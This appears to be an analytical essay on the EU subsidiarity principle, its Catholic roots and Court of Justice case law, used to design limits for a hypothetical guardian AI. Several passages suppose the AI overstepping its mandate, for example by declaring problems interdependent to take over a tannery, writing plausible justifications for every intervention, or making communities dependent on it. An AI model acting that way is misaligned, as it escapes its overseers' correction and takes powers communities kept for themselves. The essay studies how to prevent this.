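# Subsidiarity as a rule for when a guardian AI may act, and the European Union's record of enforcing it

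## What is subsidiarity, and what would it ask of a guardian AI?

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority acts only where smaller or lower ones cannot sufficiently achieve the aim. It has roots in Catholic social teaching, and since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 the European Union has used it as a legal rule for deciding whether the Union or its member states should handle a problem. The same rule is an obvious candidate for limiting a powerful AI system, if anyone ever gives one authority over communities that want to keep running their own affairs.

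Suppose two towns share a river. The upper town has a tannery that discharges into the water, and the lower town drinks the water. A federation above both towns can make rules about rivers. It might be allowed to step in only when the towns have failed, or whenever it would do a better job. These two rules can lead to different results. For example, the towns may have set up a joint water board that keeps the river clean enough to drink, while the federation's engineers could get it cleaner still. The federation would take over under the second rule but stay out under the first. It would also stay out under subsidiarity as the EU treaties define it.

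### A guardian AI, and one attempt to specify it

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system that, like a federation, has the power to enforce a short list of common rules among communities that otherwise govern themselves. A community may be a state, a region, a town or an association. Some writers on existential risk use the term for a superintelligence with worldwide authority to remove every threat to civilisation in advance. A guardian in the narrower sense used here leaves most of government to the communities, so a rule about when it may act is worth having.

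The most exact description of something like it comes from political theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines "bounded superintelligent authority" by five conditions, all of which an arrangement must meet:

1. An artificial system substantially more capable than any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters that bear on governing, holds a defined role in a multi-level system of government.
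2. A constitution confines its authority to a specified domain. Rost's examples are resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks and verifying compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that nobody has explicitly delegated upward.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, through override mechanisms that the constitution specifies.
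5. The arrangement must go through periodic reauthorisation.

Rost offers this definition for evaluation, without proposing an implementation or claiming that a version meeting all five conditions would be feasible or desirable. The definition rules out world government, unrestricted authority and the replacement of democratic self-government. It also assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate. If the system doesn't try, Rost considers the question of governance moot.

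None of the five conditions governs whether the guardian should use a power it holds, which is the question here. The second and third settle which powers it holds, and the fourth and fifth let people take those powers back. A system with a valid, recently reauthorised mandate over shared rivers and a working off switch could still overrule the towns' water board every day. Rost treats subsidiarity as a separate test, but mainly applies it to the original delegation, asking whether the lower levels had demonstrably failed, whether the mandate is in proportion to that failure, and whether anything stops the mandate from expanding. The EU treaties contain a rule for deciding whether to use a power already held.

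### Article 5(3), phrase by phrase

Four institutions make and police EU law, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) sets out their roles. The Commission, whose members may not take instructions from any government, proposes nearly all EU legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly every five years, passes laws jointly with the Council and can force the Commission to resign. The Council has one minister from each member state and usually decides by a majority of 55% of the states representing 65% of the population. The Court of Justice, with one judge from each member state, makes sure the institutions observe the treaties.

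The subsidiarity rule, in Article 5(3) of the same treaty (*Title I Common Provisions*), applies only "in areas which do not fall within its exclusive competence", where "competence" means legal power. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lists the Union's exclusive areas: the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries, the common commercial policy, and the conservation of marine biological resources under the common fisheries policy. In those areas only the Union may legislate unless it empowers the states to do so, so there is no independent lower lawmaker to defer to. The rule therefore doesn't cover the conservation of fish stocks at sea, but it does cover a polluted river, because the environment is on the list of shared areas.

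This exemption would matter more for a guardian than it does for the EU. If the drafters of its charter made the guardian the sole enforcer of a short list of common rules, all of its powers would be exclusive, and a copy of Article 5(3) there would never apply. For subsidiarity to apply, the communities must keep their own power to enforce the common rules, and the guardian must act only when their enforcement falls short.

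The next words are "only if and in so far as". "Only if" sets only a necessary condition for acting. The legal scholar Katarzyna Granat points out in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance* that the EU does not have to act every time the states fall short and the Union would do better. Under the same words, a guardian would be allowed to intervene but not required to, so anyone who wanted it to be reliable in an emergency would have to write that duty somewhere else. "In so far as" limits how much it may do. If the towns can handle the tannery but not the floods that start far upstream, the higher authority may deal with the floods but not the tannery.

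The test depends on "the objectives of the proposed action", and the higher authority is the one proposing the action. Granat is explicit that subsidiarity concerns only which level of government should pursue an objective, not the objective itself. The wording of the objective can therefore decide the outcome before anyone examines the river. If the objective is water that is safe to drink, the two towns may well achieve it themselves. If it is one identical water standard across the whole federation, no town can achieve it alone, however competent it is. EU law narrows the choice somewhat, since the objective must serve one of the aims in the treaties, but those aims are broad. A guardian that wrote its own objectives would have the same latitude, so the people who draft its charter would do well to write the objectives themselves.

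The first half of the test proper is the insufficiency condition, which requires that the objectives "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States". The word "sufficiently" sets a threshold, and a water board that keeps the river drinkable meets it even if someone else could do better. Rost, following the philosopher Andreas Follesdal, gives the usual reason for not requiring the best result. Self-rule has value apart from its results, so a community may reasonably prefer to govern itself even where a higher tier would be more efficient.

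The condition also counts every lower level of government, "either at central level or at regional and local level", so the EU may not act when a national government fails but a province can do the job. The text is less clear about whether cooperation between states counts. "The Member States", in the plural, could easily include two states that sign a treaty about their common river. Yet the European Council's *Conclusions of the Presidency* (1992), which the heads of state and government agreed at Edinburgh as a guide to the new rule, at one point compare the Community with "the individual Member States". Many cases involving shared rivers depend on this question, because two towns can often protect a river that one could seldom protect alone. A guardian's charter should state explicitly that what communities achieve by agreement with each other counts as their own achievement.

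The second half is the comparative condition. The objective must be one that can "be better achieved at Union level", and this must be so "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The last phrase limits the reasons on which the higher authority may rely. Pollution that crosses the town boundary is an effect, and a treatment works too large for either town to build is a matter of scale. On a literal reading, the federation could not rely on having cleverer engineers. That limit matters little for the EU, since the Commission's officials are not much cleverer than national ones. For a guardian, which might be far cleverer than the people it protects, it could be the most valuable phrase in the article, provided that somebody could hold the guardian to it.

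The European Council made clear in 1992 that both conditions must hold. The rule therefore forbids action when the towns do well enough, even if the higher authority would do better, and when the towns are failing but the higher authority would fail too. The Maastricht wording obscured the second situation because it described objectives as insufficiently achieved by the states and "therefore" better achieved by the Community, although one does not follow from the other. The present text uses "but can rather" instead.

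The more worrying slippage is toward applying the comparative condition alone. The Edinburgh guidelines join three considerations with "and/or", and the last is that Community action would bring clear benefits by reason of its scale or effects, so a hurried official could take clear benefits to be enough. The same guidelines required qualitative or, where possible, quantitative indicators for both halves of the test. The protocol now in force, EUR-Lex's *Protocol on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016), requires indicators only for the conclusion that the Union can do better, although it still requires a detailed statement on compliance with the principle as a whole. The glossary on the EU's official law site, EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*, omits the insufficiency condition altogether. It defines subsidiarity as the principle that, outside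 its exclusive areas, the EU does not act unless its action is more effective than action at national, regional or local level.

None of this alters the treaty, and other official accounts are more careful. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* includes both conditions, which it labels necessity and added value. But the three lapses all err in the same direction, which is the dangerous one for a guardian AI. Without the insufficiency condition, the rule gives each task to whoever performs it best, so it would do little to constrain an authority that outperforms everyone.

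### Conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality

Article 5 contains two other limits that people often confuse with subsidiarity. The European Council's guidelines present the three as questions to ask in order. All three can apply to a guardian's order about the river, such as a cap on the tanning waste the upper town may release.

The first test is conferral, the rule that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it and that all others remain with the member states. If the guardian's charter covers epidemics and weapons but not water, the guardian may not clean a poisonous river, even if no other body can, because the need for action does not give it the power to act. The European Council also insisted that subsidiarity applies only to powers that already exist and cannot call them into question.

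Suppose the charter does include pollution that crosses community boundaries. Subsidiarity then determines whether the guardian may use that power. If the towns' water board has set a cap and collects its fines, the guardian must leave the river alone. If the upper town has left the board, or the tannery ignores it and nobody can make it pay, the insufficiency condition probably holds. Because the harm crosses a boundary, the guardian has the right kind of reason to offer under the comparative condition, but it would still have to show that its own order would work better than what the towns have.

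Proportionality comes last and limits how much the guardian may do. Under Article 5(4), the content and form of Union action may not go further than the treaties' objectives require. Setting a maximum concentration where the river leaves the upper town would probably pass, but ordering the tannery to buy particular machinery probably would not, and closing it would need extraordinary grounds. The Edinburgh guidelines recommend minimum standards that leave communities free to set stricter ones. Where only some places have a problem, they advise against extending the measure to others unless necessary. Unlike subsidiarity, proportionality also applies in areas of exclusive competence.

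Subsidiarity and proportionality are easy to confuse. The phrase "in so far as" already sounds like a limit on how much to act, and Granat notes that a 1997 protocol placed its guidance on the form of EU action among the subsidiarity criteria, although form is a question of how to act and belongs with proportionality. The confusion would be harmful in a guardian AI. A system that always chose the gentlest effective measure could satisfy proportionality in every case and still intervene everywhere, all the time, because only subsidiarity gives it a reason to do nothing.

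### How far the EU case carries over

The EU is worth studying here because the authority that decides whether communities can cope is also the one that would gain from finding that they cannot. A guardian AI under a copy of Article 5(3) would start from the same position, since it would judge whether it was needed. Under the protocol published by EUR-Lex, each EU institution must itself ensure respect for subsidiarity. The Commission writes the justification for its own proposals, the Parliament and the Council decide whether to accept it, and the judges who may later review it sit on a Union court. National parliaments, which are outside the EU institutions, have so far played a modest part, triggering a formal review three times. According to the European Parliament, a 2021 working paper found that the Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching the principle.

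The differences are large, though, and most of them make the EU the easier case. When the Council adopts a law, ministers from a majority of the member states have agreed to it, so most of the communities whose competence is in doubt have agreed that they cannot manage alone. Rost's specification has no such requirement. Human institutions can suspend the guardian or decline to renew it, but they have no vote on its ordinary decisions, so it could conclude that the two towns had failed without either town agreeing. A designer could copy the Council by requiring the communities to approve each intervention, but the guardian would then act more slowly.

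People also staff the EU institutions. The Commission's members are nationals of the member states, its term ends after five years, and the Parliament can dismiss it sooner. Rost observes that legislatures ordinarily discipline a central bank or an agency by replacing its personnel, and that this has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. Overseers can then only suspend or replace the whole system, a much less targeted measure that they may hesitate to use over a single river.

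The European Parliament pointed out in 2021 that local and regional authorities implement and use approximately 70% of EU legislation. The Union therefore depends on the bodies that subsidiarity protects, and a town that thinks a law should not have been made at EU level can at least be slow to implement it. A guardian with its own means of enforcement would not need the town's help. It would also face the subsidiarity test far more often. The EU protocol applies to draft legislation and gives national parliaments eight weeks to object, while a guardian enforcing rules case by case might have to decide many times a day whether it was needed.

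The last difference is the gap in ability. Rost argues that the checks on the Commission work, as far as they do, because the states, the Parliament and the Court retain enough capacity of their own to monitor and contest what it does. Administrative law, the body of rules that governs public agencies, may be a better guide here than the EU. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on it because agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals. But agency experts are still human, and their lead over their overseers is much smaller than the one in Rost's first condition. The EU's record is therefore decent evidence about a guardian where it reflects an authority's interest in finding its own action necessary, but much weaker evidence, and probably too optimistic,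 where it depends on ministers and judges being able to follow the Commission's reasoning.

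## How did a Catholic doctrine become a clause of the EU treaty?

Popes had been setting conditions on state intervention for a century before the EU wrote subsidiarity into its law. Their rule protected persons, families and associations, whereas the treaty protects member states. The Catholic rule required the higher authority to help smaller bodies as well as leave them alone, and Article 5(3) keeps very little of that duty to help. A designer who copied the treaty clause into a guardian AI's charter would therefore copy only part of the older rule.

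### The family and the state in 1891

In 1891 Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic teaching) on the condition of industrial workers. He defended private property against the socialists, but he also denied that a wage is fair simply because both sides have agreed to it. The encyclical contains much of the idea of subsidiarity, though it does not use the word.

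He started with the family, which he called a "true society" older than any state, with "at least equal rights" in pursuing what it needs for its preservation and freedom. He thought it a serious error for a government to intrude into the household whenever it chose, and he allowed only two exceptions. If a family is in extreme distress, with no friends to advise it and no prospect of escaping by itself, the public should come to its aid. If members of a household gravely violate each other's rights, public authority should make them give each other their due.

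Leo XIII's rule for the economy was similar. Where harm threatens the general interest or a particular class, and "can in no other way be met or prevented", the public authority must step in, and the law must do no more than the remedy requires. EU law later split this into separate tests of insufficiency and proportionality. Leo XIII's insufficiency condition is strict, because it rules out intervention if the harm can be met in any other way. But he wrote that the authority "must" step in when the condition is met, while the words "only if" in Article 5(3) permit the Union to act without requiring it to.

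The rule was looser than it looks, because his list of harms was long. It included unjust burdens on workers and labour that endangered their health, but also strikes that threatened public peace, weakening family ties among workers, and working hours that left no time for religion. The EU has the same difficulty with objectives, because a strict test of necessity does little to restrain an authority if almost anything can count as the problem to be solved.

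### Quadragesimo anno and its setting

Pius XI (1931) gave the principle its name and its best-known wording in *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical marking the fortieth anniversary of Leo XIII's. The German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning prepared the draft, and historians usually credit another German Jesuit, the social theorist Gustav Gundlach, with the formula on subsidiarity.

Pius XI argued that individualism had destroyed the associations that once stood between people and their government, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State". The state had taken over their burdens and was collapsing under them. He conceded that conditions had changed and that only large associations could now do many things small ones had once done. But he held that the community does individuals a serious wrong when it takes over work they could manage themselves, and that it is likewise "a grave evil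 and disturbance of right order" to assign to a higher association what lesser ones can do.

Pius XI's 1931 formula depends on what the lesser body can do, not on whether the higher one would do it better. If the towns' water board kept the river fit to drink, a federation could not take over just because its engineers could get it cleaner. The formula contains Article 5(3)'s condition that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective, but not its condition that the Union can achieve it better.

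He gave two reasons for it. The first was justice towards the smaller body. The second was the good of the state, which would otherwise "dissipate its efforts" on lesser matters and could direct, watch, urge and restrain more effectively without them. This second reason depends on the state having limited attention, as a human government does because it has only so many ministers and so many hours in a day. A guardian AI that could run many copies of itself might have enough attention for every tannery in the federation, and then justice would be the only reason for it to hold back.

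The encyclical came out in May 1931, when Mussolini's government was in open conflict with the Church over Catholic Action, the Church's lay organisation. Pius XI named no country, but the system he described was recognisably Italy's. The state gave one approved syndicate in each trade the sole right to represent its workers or its employers. Nobody had to join, but everyone in the trade had to pay dues and was bound by the syndicate's labour agreements. Corporations of delegates from both sides directed the syndicates and were organs of the state. The state also banned strikes and lock-outs. The pope acknowledged what he saw as advantages, including cooperation between classes and the repression of socialist organisations. He then reported that some people feared the state was "substituting itself for free activity" instead of limiting itself to necessary and adequate assistance.

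The criticism is guarded, but it points to a danger that a ban on abolishing smaller bodies would not prevent. Italy's workers still had associations with members and delegates, but the state directed these associations. A guardian could likewise leave the towns' water board in place and dictate each of its decisions. A charter would have to protect the board's power to decide as well as its existence.

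### The duty to help

The Latin *subsidium* means help or support. Pius XI explained his principle by writing that social activity should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". The higher body therefore must not take over what smaller bodies can do, and must help them do it. In 1961 John XXIII counted public intervention that encourages, stimulates and supplements private effort as an application of subsidiarity.

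John Paul II (1991), in *Centesimus Annus*, stated both duties in one sentence. A higher community should not interfere in the internal life of a lower one and deprive it of its functions, but should support it in case of need and help to coordinate its activity with the rest of society. He also allowed the state to go beyond support and exercise a "substitute function" in exceptional circumstances, when a social sector or an industry is too weak, or too new, to do its own task. The reasons must be urgent, and the substitution must be as brief as possible, so that the state doesn't permanently remove functions that belong to society.

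Suppose the towns' water board has no laboratory to measure what the tannery discharges, and the tannery ignores the board's fines. The insufficiency condition in Article 5(3) probably holds, and the federation may consider setting its own limit. Under the papal version, the federation should first pay for the laboratory and make the fines enforceable. Leo XIII had recommended much the same for disputes over working hours and workplace health. He wanted societies or boards to settle them, because circumstances differ so much between places, and the state to lend its sanction and protection where needed. If the water board still failed, the federation could set the limit itself, and would hand the job back once the board was able to do it.

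The duty to help means judging communities by what they could do with assistance, not by what they can do alone. This could make a large difference for a guardian AI. A very capable guardian will find many communities insufficient if it judges them at their present strength. But if it must also count the help it could give them, its own ability becomes a reason against taking over, since a system that can design a better treatment plant can usually give the towns the design. The popes had nothing like this in mind, and the argument is limited because help is no use when the upper town can stop the pollution but does not want to. Common rules exist largely for such cases.

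Some of John Paul II's reasons for restraint apply less to a guardian AI than to a state. He complained that the welfare state wastes human energies, multiplies agencies with bureaucratic habits and spends enormous sums, and a guardian AI might avoid all three. He also argued that the people closest to a need understand it best, which might be less true if the AI were well informed. But he added that refugees, the sick and the elderly need "genuine fraternal support" as well as material care, and competent administration doesn't provide that support.

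### Magnifica Humanitas and the risk of dependence

Leo XIV returned to subsidiarity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical on AI. According to *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the Martens Centre, a Christian-democratic think tank, he reaffirms that the principle protects the freedom, creativity and responsibility of persons and communities against growing concentrations of power. He warns that the few private and state actors who control the data, infrastructure and computing power behind AI already have more influence than many states. He sees great promise in AI for education and healthcare, but is concerned about what automation may do to human agency as well as which workers it may replace.

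Pius XI was already worried about private power when he wrote of an "economic dictatorship" in the hands of a few people who controlled credit. The Martens Centre, a think tank, argues that AI adds the temptation to hand over judgement itself. It warns that citizens may lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and that digital platforms deal directly with individuals and so bypass the families, schools and local associations where people learn to take part in public life. It concludes that human judgement must not be delegated in matters of dignity, responsibility and democratic participation. The commentary includes no data on whether any of this is happening, so it is better read as a statement of what Christian democrats fear than as evidence.

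Still, the fear exposes a gap in the duty to help. If a guardian analyses the water board's samples and drafts its decisions year after year, the board may become unable to work without it, even though the guardian never formally takes over. John Paul II required only that substitution be brief, but help that never ends can have the same result. A charter with a duty to help would need a way to check whether the communities were becoming more able to act without the guardian.

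### From the Single European Act to Maastricht

The Single European Act, which the member states signed in 1986, contained the first treaty clause of this kind. It directed the European Community, the Union's forerunner, to act on the environment to the extent that it could attain the objectives better than the member states. The clause didn't mention subsidiarity or require that action by the member states be insufficient. Its comparison between the Community and the member states is the half of the present test that the 1931 encyclical lacks. Under this clause, the river would have gone to the federation's engineers.

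Those who pressed for a general rule wanted different things from it. The Länder, Germany's federal states, had lost some of their powers to Brussels through European treaties that their national government had agreed to. They wanted to limit this, and they had leverage through the Bundesrat, the chamber in which they vote on federal legislation. John Major's government in Britain also wanted to restrain Brussels, but it did not want the principle to apply inside the United Kingdom because it opposed a parliament for Scotland.

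Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, wanted closer integration and needed to reassure both of them. He was a practising Catholic, and in a speech in March 1991 he described subsidiarity much as the popes had. He argued that it limited the higher authority and also obliged that authority to give people and groups the means to achieve their ends. The treaty that the heads of government agreed at Maastricht that December included the limit but not the obligation.

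*Principles of Constitutional Law* (Weiler and Kocjan, 2004), a set of teaching materials, reprints the clause. Its first half resembles the test of 1931 and its second half the environmental clause of 1986, which may be why the drafters joined them so awkwardly with "therefore". The treaty's preamble contains a broader promise of a union in which decisions are taken "as closely as possible to the citizen", but the clause itself does not mention the citizen.

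Leaving the meaning of subsidiarity open made agreement easier, but few officials could explain the principle. Miettinen and Tervo report in *Subsidiarity, judicial review and national parliaments after Lisbon* that Delors is said to have jokingly offered a prize in 1992 for a definition.

### Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Lisbon

After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, subsidiarity took on a political purpose. Miettinen and Tervo describe it as part of the Union's response to criticism that EU law struck the wrong balance with other levels of government and lacked democratic legitimacy. The heads of state and government discussed the principle at Birmingham in October and agreed guidelines on it at Edinburgh in December.

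Those guidelines kept a small part of the duty to help. They favoured Community action that encouraged cooperation between states or supported what the states were already doing, where this would be enough to achieve the objective. But this preference was among the rules on the form of action, so it guided the choice between measures after the Community had decided to act. The Community did not have to try such support and see it fail before going further.

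The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 added a binding protocol on subsidiarity, which Weiler and Kocjan reprint in full. The protocol confirmed that the Edinburgh approach would continue to guide the institutions, but did not repeat the preference for supporting national action. It also weakened Edinburgh's demand for evidence by requiring indicators only for the conclusion that the Community could do better. The protocol now in force is still one-sided in this way.

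One passage in the Amsterdam text comes fairly close to John Paul II's requirement that interventions be brief. It called subsidiarity "a dynamic concept", under which Community action could expand where circumstances required and should shrink or stop where it was no longer justified. But the preceding paragraphs required the institutions to maintain in full the *acquis communautaire*, the body of Community law already in place. The institutions could therefore defend a law simply because it existed, even after the reason for it had gone. A guardian's charter would contain the same conflict if it allowed interventions to lapse but also treated the guardian's earlier decisions as settled.

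The Constitutional Treaty changed the text again. French and Dutch voters rejected that treaty in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty kept the new wording when it took effect in 2009. The new wording dropped the misleading "therefore" and added a reference to regional and local government, which gave the Länder some of the recognition they had wanted before Maastricht. A new protocol gave national parliaments the early-warning procedure, partly because, as Miettinen and Tervo report, judicial review had seemed ineffective. The protocol also left out Amsterdam's detailed criteria and the passage about stopping action that was no longer justified.

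### Who lost protection, and what happened to help

The encyclicals protect people and the groups they form, including families, professional associations and businesses, while Article 5(3) protects member states from the Union. A national government could strip its towns of every function without breaching it. The Lisbon Treaty's reference to regional and local level means that what those governments can achieve is also considered when deciding whether the Union may act, but it doesn't protect a region from its own national government.

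Private associations are in an even weaker position. Suppose the tanners and anglers on the river had formed a voluntary association that kept the water clean. For Pius XI, this would be an excellent reason for the state not to intervene. But on a literal reading of Article 5(3), the association is not a member state at any level, so a lawyer for the Union could argue that its success is irrelevant. A guardian's charter can avoid this problem by counting associations among the communities it protects.

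The principle also now governs a narrower range of decisions. Follesdal writes in *Subsidiarity* that such a principle can concern how to establish, allocate or use authority. The 1931 formula is mainly about allocation, since the wrong it describes is *assigning* to a higher body what a lower one can do. Article 5(3) applies only to the use of powers that the treaties have already allocated. Applied to a guardian AI, the 1931 formula would let a community object while the guardian's list of powers was still being written, whereas Article 5(3) would let it object only when the guardian came to use them.

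The duty to help survived in parts of EU law. Weiler and Kocjan also reprint the treaty articles on culture and public health as they then stood. These told the Community to encourage cooperation between member states and, if necessary, support their action. They ruled out any harmonisation of national laws to promote culture or health. The wording is very close to John Paul II's sentence. But the Community was limited to helping in these areas because the treaty withheld the power to harmonise, which is a matter of conferral rather than subsidiarity. Where the Community did have that power, the subsidiarity clause gave it no reason to try helping first.

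The Amsterdam protocol even reversed the duty in one respect. The encyclicals make the stronger body responsible for the weaker one's capacity. Under the protocol, if subsidiarity led the Community not to act, the member states had to take all appropriate measures to fulfil their treaty obligations and avoid anything that could jeopardise the treaty's objectives. That is reasonable to ask of states that have signed a treaty, but it made the smaller bodies responsible for the effort when the larger one did not act.

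### The dispute over ancestry

Scholars disagree about how much the EU clause owes to the popes. The political scientist Ken Endo (2001) traces the idea back to Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist jurist of the early seventeenth century, and draws from him a theory in which several levels of government can share sovereignty. In another essay, which the Acton Institute quotes, Endo argues that people in Denmark, and perhaps the Netherlands, understand subsidiarity from the bottom up. In the mainly Catholic south, he argues, it implies a hierarchy in which every part of society has its proper place and is subordinate to the state, like the parts of a body.

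Older Protestant practice supports him. Political Theology's *Subsidiarity from Below* points to the Synod of Emden, a Reformed church assembly of 1571. The synod denied any church authority over another in its first article, and confined itself to matters that congregations and their regional assemblies could not solve. This is recognisably an insufficiency condition, 360 years before *Quadragesimo anno*. Althusius later spent decades as Emden's chief legal officer.

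Endo's description of the Catholic view is only partly right. Pius XI did write of "subordinate groups" and a "graduated order", and he advised the supreme authority of the state to let others handle lesser matters. Leo XIII's view of the family fits Endo's description less well, since he thought the family was older than the state and did not get its rights from it.

Gareth Davies, a legal scholar whom Miettinen and Tervo quote, takes a more cynical view of subsidiarity in the EU, calling it a "masking principle" that presents a centralising polity "in a decentralizing light". If he is right, the principle's origins explain why the word was attractive more than how the clause works. The drafting history somewhat supports his view, because Delors and the British government could both endorse the word while wanting opposite things.

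The clause most likely has several sources. Delors's speech is good evidence that Catholic teaching influenced at least one of its promoters, and the insufficiency condition has both Catholic and Reformed precedents. The comparison of results, with its reference to scale and effects, has no counterpart in the encyclicals. It entered the treaties through the environmental clause and looks more like the reasoning of economists and federal lawyers about how to divide tasks between levels of government.

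The dispute matters to anyone designing a guardian, because the two traditions differ over who holds the power to begin with. In the hierarchical version, the higher authority holds it and should leave matters to the communities below, so when it is unsure, only its own restraint keeps it out. In the bottom-up version, a matter belongs to the communities until they have failed to settle it. The EU combines the two, since the states confer the powers but the Union's institutions judge whether the states have fallen short. A charter could follow Emden more closely and let the guardian take up only disputes that a community had tried to settle and then referred to it. The lower town would need the right to refer a dispute alone, because the upper town would have no reason to join in while its tannery was running.

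## Why has the Court of Justice never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity?

The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that breaches subsidiarity, but it has never done so since the principle became binding in November 1993. *The Enforceability of Subsidiarity in the EU* (Panara, 2016) finds no annulment on that ground among the Court's cases, and *The gap between political and judicial subsidiarity* (van den Brink, Huysmans and van Gruisen) reports the same. No news of a first annulment had appeared by early October 2026.

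The judges ask only whether EU legislators were entitled to think that the Union would do better than the member states acting alone, and they accept the law's objective as the legislators stated it. Legislators can usually meet that standard because they choose the objective and write the reasons. Bargaining among governments also removes some of the weaker proposals before they become law and can be challenged.

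### Working hours and bank deposits

The first major case concerned a directive on working time that the Council adopted in 1993. A directive is a type of EU law that sets a result and leaves each state to achieve it through national legislation. This one limited the average working week to 48 hours and guaranteed four weeks of paid leave. The British government challenged it in *United Kingdom v Council*, case C-84/94. It mainly argued that the Council had relied on the wrong treaty article, one on health and safety that allowed a majority of states to outvote the rest. It also argued that the Council had not shown that national laws were inadequate or that an EU-wide law would bring clear benefits.

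The Court rejected the subsidiarity argument in 1996 in a few lines. It held that once the Council had found it necessary to improve workers' protection and to harmonise conditions, achieving this through minimum requirements "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". Britain or any other state could have passed a 48-hour limit by itself, but none could make the others pass one too. The subsidiarity argument therefore failed because the Council had included harmonisation in the objective.

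The Court did annul one sentence of the directive, on including Sunday in principle in the weekly rest period, because the Council had not explained why Sunday had more to do with workers' health than any other day. So the judges were willing to reject a poor reason when they could recognize it without having to estimate anything.

The second case concerned only whether the legislators had given reasons. A 1994 directive required every state to have a scheme that would repay at least 20,000 ecus (the euro's forerunner) to a customer of a failed bank. German private banks already ran a voluntary scheme with much higher cover, and the German government objected to making membership compulsory. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-233/94), it argued that the legislators had failed to explain how the directive complied with subsidiarity, not that the directive breached it.

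In 1997 the Court found the explanation in the directive's preamble. The legislators had written that depositors needed minimum protection wherever their money was, since a bank with branches in several states might fail. They added that the states' response to an earlier Commission recommendation had not fully achieved the desired result. The Court considered this enough and did not require the preamble to mention subsidiarity by name.

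The point about the recommendation is decent, because the Commission had tried encouragement before compulsion, roughly the order the popes favoured. But the Court did not check how badly the states had responded. It only checked that the legislators had put their view on the question in writing. A guardian AI could easily meet this requirement, since a system capable of managing a river could also write a plausible preamble for any intervention. The towns could still test the written reasons against what they know about their own water, but this would be useful only if somebody had the power to act on the result.

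### From roaming charges to menthol cigarettes

The Court began to discuss the substance of subsidiarity in the early 2000s. In a 2002 case brought by British American Tobacco (C-491/01), it confirmed that the principle applies to laws that harmonise national rules for the internal market. One of its advisers had argued two years earlier that it does not, because only the Union can harmonise. The Court then considered whether the member states could achieve the directive's aim of removing barriers to the tobacco trade while protecting health. It held that they could not, and treated the differences between their laws as proof.

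*Vodafone*, case C-58/08, involved a more serious argument about how a market works. A 2007 regulation, which unlike a directive applies directly in every state, capped the wholesale prices mobile networks could charge each other when a customer used a phone abroad, and the retail prices they could charge the customer. Several operators challenged it in a London court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. They argued that even if the Union had to cap wholesale prices, it could have left retail prices to the states.

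The Court disagreed in 2010. It relied on the Commission's finding that wholesale and retail prices depended on each other so closely that a cap on one alone could disrupt the market. The Court held that the legislators "could legitimately take the view" that they had to regulate both. This is a much better answer than the one in the working-time case because it rests on a factual claim that could have been false. If the two prices had been independent, the argument for Union control of retail prices would have been weak. But the Court still asked only whether the legislators' view was legitimate.

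In *Estonia v Parliament and Council* (case C-508/13), Estonia, which believed it was already doing well, challenged a 2013 directive on company accounts that limited the financial information states could demand from small firms. It argued, among other things, that the legislators had not taken proper account of the situation of individual states. The Court dismissed the action in 2015. The directive had two aims, to make accounts comparable across borders and to spare small firms paperwork. The judges held that these aims were interdependent, so the legislators could pursue both at Union level even if the states could better achieve the second. They added that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers according to the situation of any particular state.

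Suppose ten towns share a river, nine of them let their tanneries pollute it, and the tenth has cleaned up its stretch. On the Court's reading, the tenth town's success would not stop the federation from regulating it too. The words "in so far as" in Article 5(3) could support a narrower measure that covers only the nine, but the Court has not read them as requiring one. A charter meant to protect each community would have to require the guardian to judge each one separately.

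The Court explained its approach most fully in May 2016, when it upheld a directive that banned menthol cigarettes, among other measures. Poland had challenged the ban directly before the Court in case C-358/14, arguing that only a few states had a sizeable menthol market and that those states could deal with any harm themselves. Tobacco companies had challenged the directive in the English courts, which led to *Philip Morris Brands*, case C-547/14. The Court said it reviews compliance with both the substantive conditions in Article 5(3) and the procedural safeguards in the protocol. On substance, it asks whether the legislators were entitled to consider, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could better achieve the objective.

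This formula contains the comparative condition but leaves out the insufficiency condition. The Court then discussed what the states could do, but again relied on the interdependence of the directive's two aims. The judges accepted that the states might be able to protect young people's health as well as the Union could. But if some states banned menthol and others allowed it, this would obstruct trade, which the directive was also meant to ease. The legislators could therefore pursue both aims together at Union level.

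A guardian could use the same argument to extend its authority. If it had good grounds to manage the floods on the towns' river but not to run the tannery, it might point out that floodwater spreads tanning waste over the fields, declare the two problems interdependent, and take over the tannery. The connection would be real, as it was for roaming prices, but most things on a river are connected. The communities would need a rule that depends on how strong the connection is and whether the guardian could deal with the floods while the towns kept the tannery.

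### What the Advocates General wanted

Before many judgments, an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, publishes an opinion proposing how to decide the case. The judges do not have to follow it. Van den Brink and colleagues find that most Advocates General defer to the legislators much as the Court does, but that some opinions contain substantive and comprehensive assessments of subsidiarity. They argue that national parliaments could use such assessments to make their own objections more specific.

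Miguel Poiares Maduro's opinion in *Vodafone* shows how such an assessment could work. He wanted the legislators to give a reasonable justification for acting at Union level, beyond the wish to harmonise, and he found one in the incentives of national authorities. Roaming is a cross-border activity, and national politics tends to neglect people who use services across borders, so the Union was more likely to weigh all the costs and benefits.

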